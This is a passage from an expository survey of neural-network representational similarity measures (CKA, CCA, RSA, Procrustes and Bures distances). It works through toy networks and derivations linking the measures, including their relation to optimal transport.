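Since whitening sets all the eigenvalues to 1, the CKA formula applied to whitened data becomes

CKA(X̃, Ỹ) = Σᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ / √(N_X N_Y)

where N_X and N_Y are the numbers of neurons. If the widths are equal, the right-hand side is the mean squared CCA. If they differ, the mean squared CCA equals CKA(X̃, Ỹ) multiplied by √(N_wide / N_narrow). The correction can be large. When a network with 10 neurons is an exact linear function of one with 1,000, the mean squared CCA is 1, but CKA on the whitened data is only 10/√10,000, or 0.1. A ranking of networks with many different widths can thus depend on which divisor the software uses.

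The step from CKA to CCA is an example of a general result. Kornblith and colleagues prove that whitening the data first turns any measure that is unaffected by rotations and reflections into one that is unaffected by every invertible linear map. For any such map A, the columns of X and XA span the same space. Whitening makes the columns of each matrix perpendicular with length 1, so one whitened matrix is a rotation or reflection of the other, and the measure gives the same value for both.

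Whitening also explains how RSA is related to CCA, the third measure in the title of Williams's 2024 paper. Start with RSA that uses squared Mahalanobis distances, based on the covariance of the responses themselves:

dᵢⱼ² = (xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹(xᵢ − xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the response to stimulus i, written as a column. (Covariance normally includes a division by the number of stimuli, which cancels in the final score.) Let K̃ = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ be the kernel matrix of the whitened data. Multiplying out the brackets gives

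dᵢⱼ² = K̃ᵢᵢ + K̃ⱼⱼ − 2K̃ᵢⱼ

This relationship between distances and kernels makes centered RSA equal to CKA, so centered RSA with these distances is CKA(X̃, Ỹ). It equals the mean squared CCA when the widths are equal and otherwise differs from it by the factor above.

This holds for the four pictures. After whitening, the squared distances in network A are 2 between the elephant and the bicycle and between the mouse and the truck, and 1 for every other pair. Network B has the same squared distances, so its CCA score with A is 1. In network E, the pairs with a squared distance of 2 are instead the elephant and the truck, and the mouse and the bicycle. Centering the squared-distance tables of A and E and taking their cosine gives 0.5, which is their CCA score.

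Most published RSA with Mahalanobis distances does not meet the condition for this equality. As *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) explains, neuroscientists use the distance to normalize for noise, so that noisy recording channels count for less. The matrix in the middle of the formula is then the inverse of the noise covariance, which researchers can estimate from repeated presentations of the same stimulus. The score is a CCA score only if the noise has the same covariance as the responses to different stimuli, up to a constant factor.

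Fully whitened distances also become useless in wide networks. With M − 1 independent neurons, a network's patterns span the whole space of centered patterns, and K̃ is the centering matrix C. Every pair of stimuli is then at the same squared distance, 2, whatever the network has learned, so CCA cannot tell such layers apart.

### Regression as CKA with one side whitened

Regression lies between the other two scores, since its weights include the eigenvalues of the predicted network but not those of the predicting one. Whitening only Y in the CKA formula gives

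CKA(X, Ỹ) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢoᵢⱼ / (√Σᵢλᵢ² √N_Y)

The numerator is the same as in R². Dividing one score by the other leaves √N_Y √Σλᵢ² / Σλᵢ. The participation ratio of X, computed from the eigenvalues of K_X, is PR_X = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², so

R²(X from Y) = CKA(X, Ỹ) × √(N_Y / PR_X)

The participation ratio is 1 when one component has all the variance, and N_X when the variance is equal in all directions. For network A it is 400/272, or 1.47. When predicting A from H, for instance, we multiply the CKA between A and whitened H, 0.171, by √(2/1.47) to get the R² of 0.2 in the table. Kornblith and colleagues mistakenly print the formula with the number of neurons in X instead of the number in Y, which has no effect when the two are equal.

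The participation ratio is constant for a fixed X, so if researchers predict one set of brain recordings from several candidate networks of the same width, R² and CKA(X, Ỹ) will rank the candidates identically. Ordinary CKA may rank them differently because it also depends on how each candidate distributes its variance. When candidates differ in width, R² tends to be higher for the wider ones, and any candidate with M − 1 independent neurons has an R² of 1 on the data used for the fit.

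The formula also gives the CKA between a network and a whitened copy of itself. R² is 1 in that case, so CKA is √(PR_X / N_X), which is 0.86 for network A. CKA can be close to 0 when the network's variance is concentrated in a few of its many directions.

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is a weighted average of the canonical correlations and is closely related to linear regression. Let hᵢ be the pattern over stimuli of the i-th canonical direction in X, scaled to length 1, and xⱼ the activations of neuron j. PWCCA weights the canonical correlation ρᵢ by Σⱼ |hᵢᵀxⱼ|. Kornblith and colleagues show that weighting ρᵢ² by Σⱼ (hᵢᵀxⱼ)² instead gives exactly R² when X is the narrower network. This sum of squares is M times the variance of X along hᵢ, and ρᵢ² is the fraction of that variance that linear regression on Y explains. Rotating the activations can change the sums of absolute values but not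 the sums of squares, so PWCCA, unlike R², depends on the choice of axes. For networks A and H, PWCCA is 0.33 and R² is 0.2.

### Cutting off or shrinking the small components

The instability of CCA arises when a matrix has a large condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value). A slight change in the activations can then completely alter the patterns of the smallest components, which count as much as the largest. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) leaves them out. If it keeps k components of X and l components of Y, the mean squared version of the score is

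SVCCA = Σ oᵢⱼ over i ≤ k and j ≤ l, divided by the smaller of k and l

so each component has a weight of either 1 or 0. Instead of the usual 99% threshold, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, keep the ten largest components of each representation.

An all-or-nothing weight can make the score depend heavily on the threshold. The animal–vehicle component accounts for 80% of the variance in network A. With a threshold of 99%, SVCCA keeps both components, and the score is 1 for A and B and 0.5 for A and E. With a threshold of 80%, it keeps only the largest component of each network, so the score for A and B falls to 0 and the score for A and E rises to 1. SVCCA is also only partly invariant to linear maps, because a map that changes which components are large can change which ones SVCCA keeps.

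Ridge regularization changes the weights gradually. Vinod proposed a version for CCA, the canonical ridge, in 1976. It adds a penalty κ on the size of the weights that combine the neurons, and this multiplies the variance of each whitened component by

λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ)

Components with eigenvalues far above κ keep a weight near 1, and components far below it have a weight close to λᵢ/κ. The total needs rescaling, because otherwise it shrinks toward 0 as κ grows. One of the divisors that Kornblith and colleagues consider turns the result into CKA on the partially whitened data. At κ = 0 this is CCA (for equal widths), and as κ goes to infinity all the weights become proportional to the eigenvalues and the score becomes ordinary linear CKA. For networks A and B, it takes these values:

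| κ | 0 | 4 | 16 | 100 | infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.47 |

Regression also belongs to this family. Setting κ to 0 for Y and letting κ go to infinity for X gives CKA(X, Ỹ) with the divisor used above, and R² with a different divisor.

Kornblith and colleagues nevertheless advise against the canonical ridge for exploratory work. Choosing the penalty κ by cross-validation, which tests each value on stimuli left out of the fit, takes a lot of computation. The best value also depends on the number of stimuli, which would bias the score. They add that choosing a penalty to improve predictions on new data makes it less clear what "similarity" means. They leave open whether some other weighting of the overlaps would suit particular purposes better than CKA's.

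The partial whitening of Williams and colleagues adjusts the variances similarly, but their score uses the nuclear norm instead of the Frobenius norm, so it does not lead to CKA.

### Older names for the same scores

The link between CKA and CCA also holds between their older counterparts, the RV coefficient and Yanai's GCD measure. When two tables have equal width, their GCD is the RV coefficient of their whitened versions. Robert and Escoufier presented the RV coefficient in 1976 as a unifying tool for linear multivariate methods. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) still gives the name "RV coefficient" alongside CKA. Yanai's measure appears in a 1984 review of matrix correlations by Ramsay, ten Berge and Styan.

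### Flat and steep spectra

Under this formula, how much the choice of measure matters depends on the networks' eigenvalue spectra. If each spectrum is flat, meaning that all its nonzero eigenvalues are equal, the eigenvalues cancel and only the overlaps remain. CKA, R² and mean squared CCA are then equal for networks of the same width, and for networks of different widths they differ by a fixed factor that depends only on the widths. If the spectra are steep, CKA depends mainly on the few largest components, while CCA still weights all components equally.

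The table shows how large the difference can be for two hypothetical networks with 100 components each and identical spectra. The networks share some components exactly, and all other overlaps are 0. In the spectrum labeled 1/i, the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i. SVCCA keeps the top components that together explain 99% of the variance.

| Spectrum | Shared components | CKA | R² | SVCCA | Mean squared CCA |
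|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | any 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1/i | largest 3 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1/i² | largest 3 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 1/i | all except the largest 3 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With the 1/i spectrum, CKA is close to 1 for networks that share only the three largest of their 100 components, and falls to 0.17 for networks that differ only in those three. The variance is not especially concentrated, since the participation ratio of this spectrum is about 16, but the three largest components still dominate CKA because it multiplies the eigenvalues of both networks, which squares them for matching components. R² uses the eigenvalues only once, so its value falls between those of CKA and CCA.

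SVCCA behaves much more like CCA than like CKA here. To retain 99% of the variance, it keeps 95 components with the 1/i spectrum and 38 with the 1/i² spectrum, and it weights them all equally. Dropping the last 1% of the variance makes the calculation more stable but shifts little emphasis toward the large components.

Kang and colleagues describe strongly decaying eigenvalues as ubiquitous in neural recordings. They model the i-th eigenvalue as i^(−1−δ), where a larger δ means a faster decay. The two steep spectra in the table correspond to δ = 0 and δ = 1.

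Kornblith and colleagues tested which components their CIFAR-10 networks share by multiplying the component patterns of one network by the kernel matrix of another with different starting weights. A network's own kernel matrix scales each of its patterns by the eigenvalue without changing the direction. The other network's matrix did nearly the same to the patterns with large eigenvalues, but not to the rest. The shared part had far fewer dimensions than the layer had neurons. In the last layer before the output, which has 64 units, it had about 10 dimensions, the same as the number of image classes. These networks therefore resemble the second and third rows of the table, where CKA is high and CCA is low. If 10 of 64 components matched perfectly and the others did not overlap, the mean squared CCA would be 10/64, or about 0.16.

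*Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* found that, in brain imaging data, CKA showed relatively more alignment than Pearson-based RSA in the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects, and less in early visual areas. The paper attributes this to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components. That may not explain the difference, because large components also dominate the Euclidean distances used in much RSA, and centered RSA on squared distances weights components exactly as CKA does. Unequal weighting of components separates CKA from CCA more clearly than from RSA.

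A steep spectrum allows the scores to disagree but does not guarantee that they will. If two networks share all their components in the same order and have proportional eigenvalues, every score is 1, however steep the spectrum. The scores differ when large components match better or worse than small ones.

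## Procrustes distance as a rotation fit and as a distance between kernel matrices

CKA, regression and mean squared CCA all add up squared overlaps between principal components, whereas Procrustes distance comes from the statistics of shape. In 1977 David Kendall defined the shape of a set of landmark points as what is left when one ignores their position, rotation and size. For a neural network, the landmarks are its responses to the M stimuli, which form M points in a space with one axis per neuron. The Procrustes distance between two such sets of points is found by rotating or reflecting one to fit the other, but it can also be computed from their kernel matrices without any fitting.

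### Generalized shape metrics

Williams and colleagues extended Kendall's approach to a family of distances that they call generalized shape metrics. Each one combines a preprocessing step with a set G of allowed maps. The preprocessing turns X into a new matrix X′ without reference to the other network, and Y into Y′ likewise. The distance is what remains after the best allowed map:

d(X, Y) = min ‖X′ − Y′T‖_F, over all T in G

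Another version scales X′ and Y′ to a Frobenius norm of 1 and takes the smallest possible angle between X′ and Y′T. If the preprocessing is centering and G contains all rotations and reflections, the first formula is the Procrustes distance and the angle is the Riemannian shape distance.

A smaller set of maps makes the comparison stricter. If G contains only permutations, each neuron of one network is paired with exactly one neuron of the other. Finding the best pairing is a standard optimization problem whose solution time grows with the cube of the number of neurons. For networks A and B from the first section (without the constant neuron B3), the best permutation swaps B1 and B2. The best rotation or reflection is the same swap, so both distances are 2.8.

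Kendall's theory allows rotations but not reflections. For A and B in two dimensions, excluding reflections raises the distance to √40 ≈ 6.3, because swapping two neurons is a reflection, which no rotation can reproduce. Since the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, a distance between networks has to allow reflections too.

Williams and colleagues also designed a metric for convolutional layers, which apply the same filters at every position in an image. The activations form a grid of positions with several channels at each. Most comparisons flatten this grid into one list of neurons, so a rotation can mix activations from different positions. The convolutional metric allows rotations among the channels, but the positions can only shift together. The best shifts were usually close to zero in the networks they tested, so they suggest leaving out the shifts and treating each position in each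 image as a separate stimulus, which makes the calculation much faster.

### Why the maps have to preserve distance

The formula gives a metric, which is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, if G is a group of isometries. This means that every map in G preserves the distance between any two matrices, and that G contains the identity, the inverse of each of its maps, and the composition of any two of them.

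The proof of the triangle inequality uses both conditions. Let X, Y and Z be three preprocessed representations, S the best map from Y to X, and T the best map from Z to Y. Because G is a group, TS is an allowed map from Z to X, although perhaps not the best one. Therefore

d(X, Z) ≤ ‖X − ZTS‖ ≤ ‖X − YS‖ + ‖YS − ZTS‖ = d(X, Y) + d(Y, Z)

The second inequality is the ordinary triangle inequality for matrices. In the last step, ‖YS − ZTS‖ equals ‖Y − ZT‖ because S is an isometry. Symmetry follows similarly, since ‖X − YS‖ equals ‖XS⁻¹ − Y‖ and S⁻¹ is also an allowed map.

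If G contains maps that aren't isometries, d can violate the triangle inequality and symmetry. For example, let G contain every multiplication by a nonzero number. These maps form a group, but most of them change distances. Take three networks with one neuron each and the centered activations x = (2, 2, −2, −2), y = x/10 and z = (2, 0, 0, −2). Multiplying y by 10 gives x, so d(x, y) = 0. The best multiple of z for matching y is 0.1z, so d(y, z) is 0.28. The best multiple for matching x is z itself, so d(x, z) is 2.83. The sum d(x, y) + d(y, z) is therefore only a tenth of d(x, z), which violates the triangle inequality. The distance isn't symmetric either, because d(z, x) is 2.

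Rotations and reflections are the only maps that preserve all distances when they multiply an activation matrix from the right. The family therefore excludes linear regression, whose maps can stretch or compress the activations. It can still include a metric that is invariant to every invertible linear map, but that invariance has to come from preprocessing. Whitening each network's activations separately provides it by removing the stretching before alignment.

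Researchers often turn a similarity score into a dissimilarity by subtracting it from 1. If the score is the cosine of an angle θ, the result is close to θ²/2 for small angles, and squares violate the triangle inequality. For example, two steps of 10 degrees have dissimilarities of 0.015 each, which add up to 0.030, but a single step of 20 degrees has a dissimilarity of 0.060. The angle itself satisfies the triangle inequality, and using it doesn't change which pairs of networks count as most similar. The angle whose cosine is linear CKA is a metric for the same reason.

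Williams and colleagues found such violations when they compared 48 regions of the mouse brain using 1 minus the cosine of the Riemannian shape distance. Of the 1,128 pairs of regions, 17 violated the triangle inequality with at least one third region. With RSA using Spearman correlation, 14 pairs did. In a collection of artificial networks, about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs had violations at the first layer. Clustering the brain regions by the Riemannian shape distance itself gave a somewhat different tree from clustering them by 1 minus its cosine.

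### Partial whitening, from Procrustes to CCA

The partial whitening introduced in the first section multiplies the centered X by αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2). It leaves the principal components in place and changes each singular value s of X to

αs + (1 − α)

The angle after the best rotation is a metric for every α from 0 to 1. At α = 1 it is the Riemannian shape distance, and at α = 0 its cosine is the mean canonical correlation if the networks have equal width.

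Intermediate values need care, because Williams and colleagues use two different formulas. Their supplement instead multiplies X by ((1 − α)XᵀX + αI)^(−1/2), which changes s to s/√((1 − α)s² + α). This version corresponds to Vinod's canonical ridge from the previous section, with the penalty κ = α/(1 − α). The main paper also describes its scores as ridge-regularized canonical correlations, but strictly speaking only the formula in the supplement gives these. The two agree at the endpoints and can be far apart elsewhere, as the cosines for networks A and B show:

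| α | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula in the main paper | 1 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Formula in the supplement | 1 | 0.997 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Both formulas also depend on the units of the activations when α is between 0 and 1, since they combine s or s² with a constant. At α = 0.5, multiplying both networks' activations by 10 lowers the main formula's score from 0.88 to 0.81. Adding stimuli has a similar effect, because XᵀX is a sum over stimuli rather than an average. A value of α from one paper is therefore hard to reuse on another data set unless the activations in both are scaled the same way.

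### Finding the best rotation

Finding the rotation does not require a search. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖X − YQ‖_F² = ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ)

Rotating Y does not change its norm, so the best Q is the one that makes the overlap tr(XᵀYQ) as large as possible. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a rotation or reflection, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation or reflection. Let XᵀY = USVᵀ be this decomposition, where S is diagonal and contains the singular values σ₁, σ₂, …. A trace does not change when the first factor in a product moves to the end, so

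tr(XᵀYQ) = tr(USVᵀQ) = tr(SZ) = Σᵢ σᵢzᵢᵢ, where Z = VᵀQU

Z is a product of rotations and reflections, so it is itself a rotation or reflection, and none of its entries can exceed 1. Since the singular values are never negative, the sum is largest when every zᵢᵢ is 1, which makes Z the identity matrix and Q = VUᵀ. The largest possible overlap is the sum of the singular values, the nuclear norm ‖XᵀY‖∗.

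The psychometrician Peter Schönemann published this solution in 1966. Williams and colleagues state it with Q = UVᵀ, which is a misprint, since their proof gives VUᵀ. Code that uses UVᵀ rotates the activations in the opposite direction.

Putting the best overlap into the two distances gives

P(X, Y)² = ‖X‖_F² + ‖Y‖_F² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

cos θ(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F)

For networks A and B, both squared norms are 20 and the nuclear norm is 16. The squared Procrustes distance is 20 + 20 − 32 = 8, and the cosine is 16/20 = 0.8.

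### The same distance from two kernel matrices

The Bures distance compares two positive semidefinite matrices, which are symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues. Every kernel matrix is of this kind. Such a matrix K has exactly one positive semidefinite square root, K^½, with the same eigenvectors as K and the square roots of its eigenvalues. The definition of the Bures distance uses a quantity called the fidelity:

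F(K_X, K_Y) = tr[(K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½)^½]

B(K_X, K_Y)² = tr K_X + tr K_Y − 2F(K_X, K_Y)

Dividing the fidelity by √(tr K_X tr K_Y) gives the normalized Bures similarity (NBS), which runs from 0 to 1. These formulas contain no explicit terms for neurons or rotations, but Harvey and colleagues proved that the Bures distance between two networks' kernel matrices equals the networks' Procrustes distance, and that NBS equals the cosine of their Riemannian shape distance.

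The squared norm ‖X‖_F² is the same as tr K_X, because both add up the squares of all the activations. It remains to show that the fidelity equals the nuclear norm of XᵀY. The proof depends on the fact that for any two matrices P and R, the products PR and RP have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If PRv = λv for some vector v, multiplying both sides by R gives RP(Rv) = λ(Rv), so λ is also an eigenvalue of RP. Moving one factor at a time from the front of a product to the end shows that these three matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues:

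XᵀK_Y X,  K_Y K_X,  K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½

The first is XᵀY times its own transpose, so its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of XᵀY, and the sum of their square roots is the nuclear norm. For the last matrix, the sum of the square roots of the eigenvalues is the fidelity. The eigenvalues are the same, and therefore

F(K_X, K_Y) = ‖XᵀY‖∗

In the example, K_X has eigenvalues 16 for the animal–vehicle pattern and 4 for the size pattern, and K_Y has 4 and 16. The product K_X^½ K_Y K_X^½ has eigenvalue 64 for both patterns, so the fidelity is √64 + √64 = 16, which equals the nuclear norm.

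The result also connects Procrustes distance to RSA. A centered RDM of squared Euclidean distances is −2 times the centered kernel matrix, so two such RDMs are enough to calculate the Procrustes distance, which is 0 exactly when the RDMs are identical. The size of the data determines which form is faster to compute. XᵀY has a row or column for each neuron and K has one for each stimulus, so the rotation fit is much faster for 10,000 images and 500 neurons.

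Harvey and colleagues add in a conference summary that the result extends to nonlinear kernels. For example, the Gaussian kernel corresponds to a space with infinitely many dimensions, too many to write down a rotation matrix. The fidelity of the two centered kernel matrices still gives the distance after the best rotation in that space.

### Uhlmann's theorem

Quantum theorists know the equality of fidelity and best overlap as Uhlmann's theorem. A kernel matrix K does not determine the activations behind it, since XXᵀ stays the same when X is rotated. Conversely, any two representations with the same width and the same kernel matrix are rotations or reflections of each other. The theorem applies to all the representations that could lie behind K_X and K_Y:

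F(K_X, K_Y) = max |tr(XᵀY)|, over all X and Y with XXᵀ = K_X and YYᵀ = K_Y

The maximum is over rotations of both X and Y, but the overlap depends only on the rotation of one relative to the other, so this is the same problem we solved above with the singular value decomposition. The number of neurons doesn't affect the maximum, as long as each network has at least as many neurons as the larger of the ranks of K_X and K_Y.

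In quantum theory, K corresponds to a density matrix, a positive semidefinite matrix with trace 1 that describes a physical system whose state is uncertain. One can always treat such a system as part of a larger one whose state is known exactly, and X corresponds to that larger state. Fidelity is the greatest possible overlap between a larger state compatible with one density matrix and a larger state compatible with the other. A kernel matrix divided by its trace has the mathematical properties of a density matrix, and NBS is the fidelity between two kernel matrices normalized this way. Harvey and colleagues print the corresponding formula with K_X divided by the trace of K_Y, which is another misprint.

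Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017) express the same fact as a distance in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*. The Bures distance between K_X and K_Y is the smallest Frobenius distance between a matrix X with XXᵀ = K_X and a matrix Y with YYᵀ = K_Y. They note that for density matrices, quantum theorists usually define it as √(1 − F), which is smaller by a factor of √2.

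For any stimulus pattern, the share of a network's total variance that lies along it can differ between two networks by at most √(1 − NBS²). For A and B the limit is 0.6, and the size pattern reaches it, with shares of 0.2 and 0.8. The limit follows from the Fuchs–van de Graaf inequality in quantum theory, which relates fidelity to the nuclear norm of the difference between two density matrices.

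*The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) derives a similar guarantee for the covariance matrices of neurons instead of the kernel matrices of stimuli. The Bures distance between neuron covariance matrices is a different quantity from the one between kernel matrices. It is 0 for networks A and B, because both have the same neuron covariance matrix (diagonal entries 16 and 4, zeros elsewhere), even though the networks emphasize different features. This distance does not depend on which stimulus caused which response, and it changes if one network's neurons are rotated or renumbered.

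### Networks of different widths

Defining Procrustes distance as a rotation fit requires two matrices of the same width. Williams and colleagues proposed either adding columns of zeros to the narrower one or reducing both to the same number of principal components. The duality makes this step unnecessary, because kernel matrices are M × M whatever the number of neurons, and the nuclear norm is defined for a rectangular XᵀY.

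Padding the smaller network with zeros gives exactly the same distance as the kernel matrices, but reducing the larger network to fewer components can change the distance. Suppose one network is neuron A1 alone and the other is all of network A. The squared norms are 16 and 20 and the nuclear norm is 16, so the squared distance is 16 + 20 − 32 = 4. The distance is therefore 2, the length of the missing column A2. If we first reduce network A to its largest component, the distance becomes 0.

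The triangle inequality also holds when the representations have different widths, because it holds for the Bures distance between all positive semidefinite matrices of the same size. Bhatia and colleagues prove this by aligning one matrix with a second and the second with a third, as in the proof for shape metrics above. Harvey and colleagues note that classical shape theory rarely considers sets of points in spaces of different dimensions.

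### Interpolating between representations

A metric on kernel matrices can also guide how to move from one representation to another. Linear CKA treats kernel matrices as ordinary lists of numbers, so one natural way to move between them is to mix them entry by entry, as αK_X + (1 − α)K_Y. The mixture is a valid kernel matrix for α between 0 and 1, but may not be outside that range. With α = 1.5, networks A and B give the eigenvalues 1.5 × 16 − 0.5 × 4 = 22 and 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 16 = −2, and a network's kernel matrix cannot have a negative eigenvalue.

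In the Bures geometry, we rotate Y onto X and then mix the activations. For A and B, this mixes the singular values instead of the eigenvalues. With α = 1.5, the new singular values are 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 5 and 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the eigenvalues of the new kernel matrix are 5² = 25 and 1² = 1. The result is always a valid kernel matrix because it is computed from actual activations.

Harvey and colleagues point out that such extrapolation can occur when researchers train networks to increase their CKA with a target. They recommend deciding case by case whether the simpler geometry is good enough, and don't conclude that the Bures geometry is better in general.

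### Many stimuli or many neurons

The stimuli in an experiment are usually a sample from a much larger set, such as all natural images. Neuroscientists also record a sample of neurons, often 100 to 1,000 from a region with many more. A useful distance should therefore converge to a fixed value as either sample grows. Procrustes distance keeps growing because it adds up differences over all cells of the table, so Harvey and colleagues divide it by √(NM) for two networks with N neurons each and M stimuli.

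With more and more stimuli, the kernel matrices grow without limit, but the tables that relate neurons keep their size. XᵀX/M, YᵀY/M and XᵀY/M converge to the true covariances Σ_X, Σ_Y and Σ_XY, by the law of large numbers. The squared and normalized distance therefore converges to

(tr Σ_X + tr Σ_Y − 2‖Σ_XY‖∗) / N

If we instead record more and more neurons, it is the rotation that becomes infinitely large, while the kernel matrices keep their size. K_X/N and K_Y/N converge to matrices K*_X and K*_Y, whose entries are the average product of a neuron's responses to two stimuli. The limit is

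(tr K*_X + tr K*_Y − 2F(K*_X, K*_Y)) / M

Because the rotation fit and the kernel formula are equal, both have both limits. How quickly real samples approach them is a separate question.

When the numbers of stimuli and neurons both increase without limit, the kernel matrix becomes a covariance operator, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a covariance matrix. Masarotto, Panaretos and Zemel (2018) studied Procrustes distance in this setting in *Procrustes Metrics on Covariance Operators and Optimal Transportation of Gaussian Processes*. They showed that if one drops components from an operator, as in the example with neuron A1, the squared distance between the original and the reduced version equals the total variance of the components removed. The reduced version therefore approaches the original as one keeps more components.

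They also show that many tiny components can add up to a substantial distance. If a kernel has n eigenvalues of 1/n each, every eigenvalue approaches 0 as n increases, but the total variance stays at 1, and so does the Procrustes distance from a network that doesn't respond at all. The Frobenius norm of the kernel, which CKA uses, is 1/√n, so it shrinks to 0.

### Optimal transport between Gaussians

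The Bures distance also appears in the theory of optimal transport, which studies how to rearrange one distribution of mass into another while minimizing the total of mass times squared distance moved. The square root of that minimum is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

To apply this to a neural network, we treat each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its centered activations, one per stimulus. We then replace these points with a Gaussian distribution that has mean zero and covariance K_X, and do the same for Y. The Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians equals the Bures distance between K_X and K_Y, and therefore the Procrustes distance between the networks.

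Bhatia and colleagues derive the equality from the covariances. Let x be a random point from the first Gaussian and y the point to which the transport plan moves it. The average cost is

E‖x − y‖² = tr K_X + tr K_Y − 2 tr M

where M is the cross-covariance of x and y. The two Gaussians fix everything except M. The largest trace that M can have, given K_X and K_Y, is the fidelity. Both problems thus have the same structure, with a rotation to choose in one and a cross-covariance in the other.

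For A and B, the plan with the smallest mean squared displacement halves the coordinate along the animal–vehicle pattern, reducing its standard deviation from 4 to 2, and doubles the coordinate along the size pattern, raising its standard deviation from 2 to 4. That displacement is (4 − 2)² + (2 − 4)² = 8, the squared Procrustes distance. In this example the principal components of both networks have the same patterns, so the Bures distance only compares the square roots of the eigenvalues.

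The Gaussians are only stand-ins, because the responses of real neurons need not follow a Gaussian distribution. If both networks have the same number of neurons, transporting the actual points from one to the other means matching neurons one to one. The resulting distance equals, up to a constant factor, the permutation distance from the beginning of this section, which is never smaller than the Procrustes distance.

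The connection lets researchers apply methods from optimal transport to neural representations. For example, Masarotto and colleagues define the average of several covariance operators as the operator with the smallest sum of squared distances to them. The rotation formula had made it difficult in earlier work by Pigoli and colleagues to show that such an average exists and is unique. Masarotto and colleagues deal with both questions easily by using the Wasserstein distance instead. Harvey and colleagues mention this literature as a resource but leave its use to future work.

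### Earlier versions of the result

Most of the mathematics is older than its use for neural networks. Donald Bures introduced his distance in 1969, and statisticians later derived the formula for transport between Gaussians. In 2017, Bhatia and colleagues collected proofs from several fields and cited the orthogonal Procrustes problem as a related case. van Oostrum (2020), in *Bures-Wasserstein Geometry*, combined further results that researchers in quantum information and optimal transport had found independently. *Metric Graph Kernels via the Tropical Torelli Map* (2025) includes a short proof of the rotation formula as part of a method for comparing graphs.

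Masarotto and colleagues came especially close to the result for neural networks. They noted that Procrustes distance depends only on XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and proved that it equals the Wasserstein distance between the corresponding Gaussians. They built on work by Pigoli and colleagues, who had used the distance to study how pronunciation varies among Romance languages. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge the earlier proof and suggest that researchers in neuroscience and machine learning overlooked it because it appeared in a technical literature about other problems.

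Both sides of the equality also appeared in work on neural networks. Tang, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity of Neural Networks with Gradients*, proposed NBS alongside CKA for comparing networks trained on different data sets, and built their kernels from both the activations and the gradients of the training loss. For a linear kernel, they simplified NBS to the sum of the singular values of XᵀY divided by ‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F. A year later, Williams and colleagues gave the same ratio as the cosine of the Riemannian shape distance. Harvey and colleagues recognized that the two scores are identical.

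### Two choices, four scores

Tang and colleagues' formulas for CKA and NBS differ in whether one squares the singular values of XᵀY before adding them up, and in the matching divisor. Whitening the data first turns these two scores into the two versions of CCA from the first section. With σᵢ for the singular values of XᵀY and ρᵢ for the canonical correlations, the scores are:

| | Squared singular values | Plain singular values |
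|---|---|---|
| Raw data (centered only) | CKA = Σσᵢ² / (‖K_X‖_F ‖K_Y‖_F) | NBS = Σσᵢ / (‖X‖_F ‖Y‖_F) |
| Whitened data | mean squared CCA = Σρᵢ² / N | mean CCA = Σρᵢ / N |

The bottom row assumes networks of equal width. Otherwise the divisors differ, as the previous section showed for mean squared CCA.

Whitening removes the influence of the eigenvalues, and squaring gives more weight to the strongest matches. When the components of two networks match one to one and in the same order, CKA is the cosine between their lists of eigenvalues, and NBS is the cosine between the square roots of these lists. NBS is therefore less dominated by the largest components. The following table compares network A with the four networks from the previous section:

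| Network | Shares with A | CKA | NBS | Mean squared CCA | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | both patterns, in reverse order of size | 0.47 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| E | the largest pattern of each | 0.94 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| G | the smallest pattern of each | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H | A's smallest pattern, H's largest | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As in the previous section, CKA and CCA rank B and E differently by closeness to A. NBS is 0.8 for both, so B and E are equally far from A in Procrustes distance. The two CCA columns are the same only because every canonical correlation here is 0 or 1. With correlations of 1 and 0.5, the mean squared CCA would be 0.625 and the mean CCA 0.75.

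Mean CCA, like NBS, can be written as a rotation fit or as a comparison of kernel matrices. As a rotation fit, it is the best overlap between the whitened activations. As a kernel comparison, it uses the fidelity between the whitened kernels K̃_X and K̃_Y. Bhatia and colleagues show that for matrices of this kind, the fidelity is the sum of the cosines of the canonical angles. These cosines are the canonical correlations.

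It is an open question whether CKA can also be written as a rotation fit. Its formula contains ‖XᵀY‖_F, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is the largest value of tr(XᵀYT) over all matrices T with a Frobenius norm of 1. The best T is proportional to YᵀX. This T generally stretches some directions more than others, so it is not a rotation, and CKA does not measure the distance left after applying it. Harvey and colleagues think that the shape and Bures distances may be the only measures that can be read both as a rotation fit and as a distance between kernel matrices. If so, they see that as a concrete reason to use these two.

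## CKA and CCA as average agreement between linear decoders

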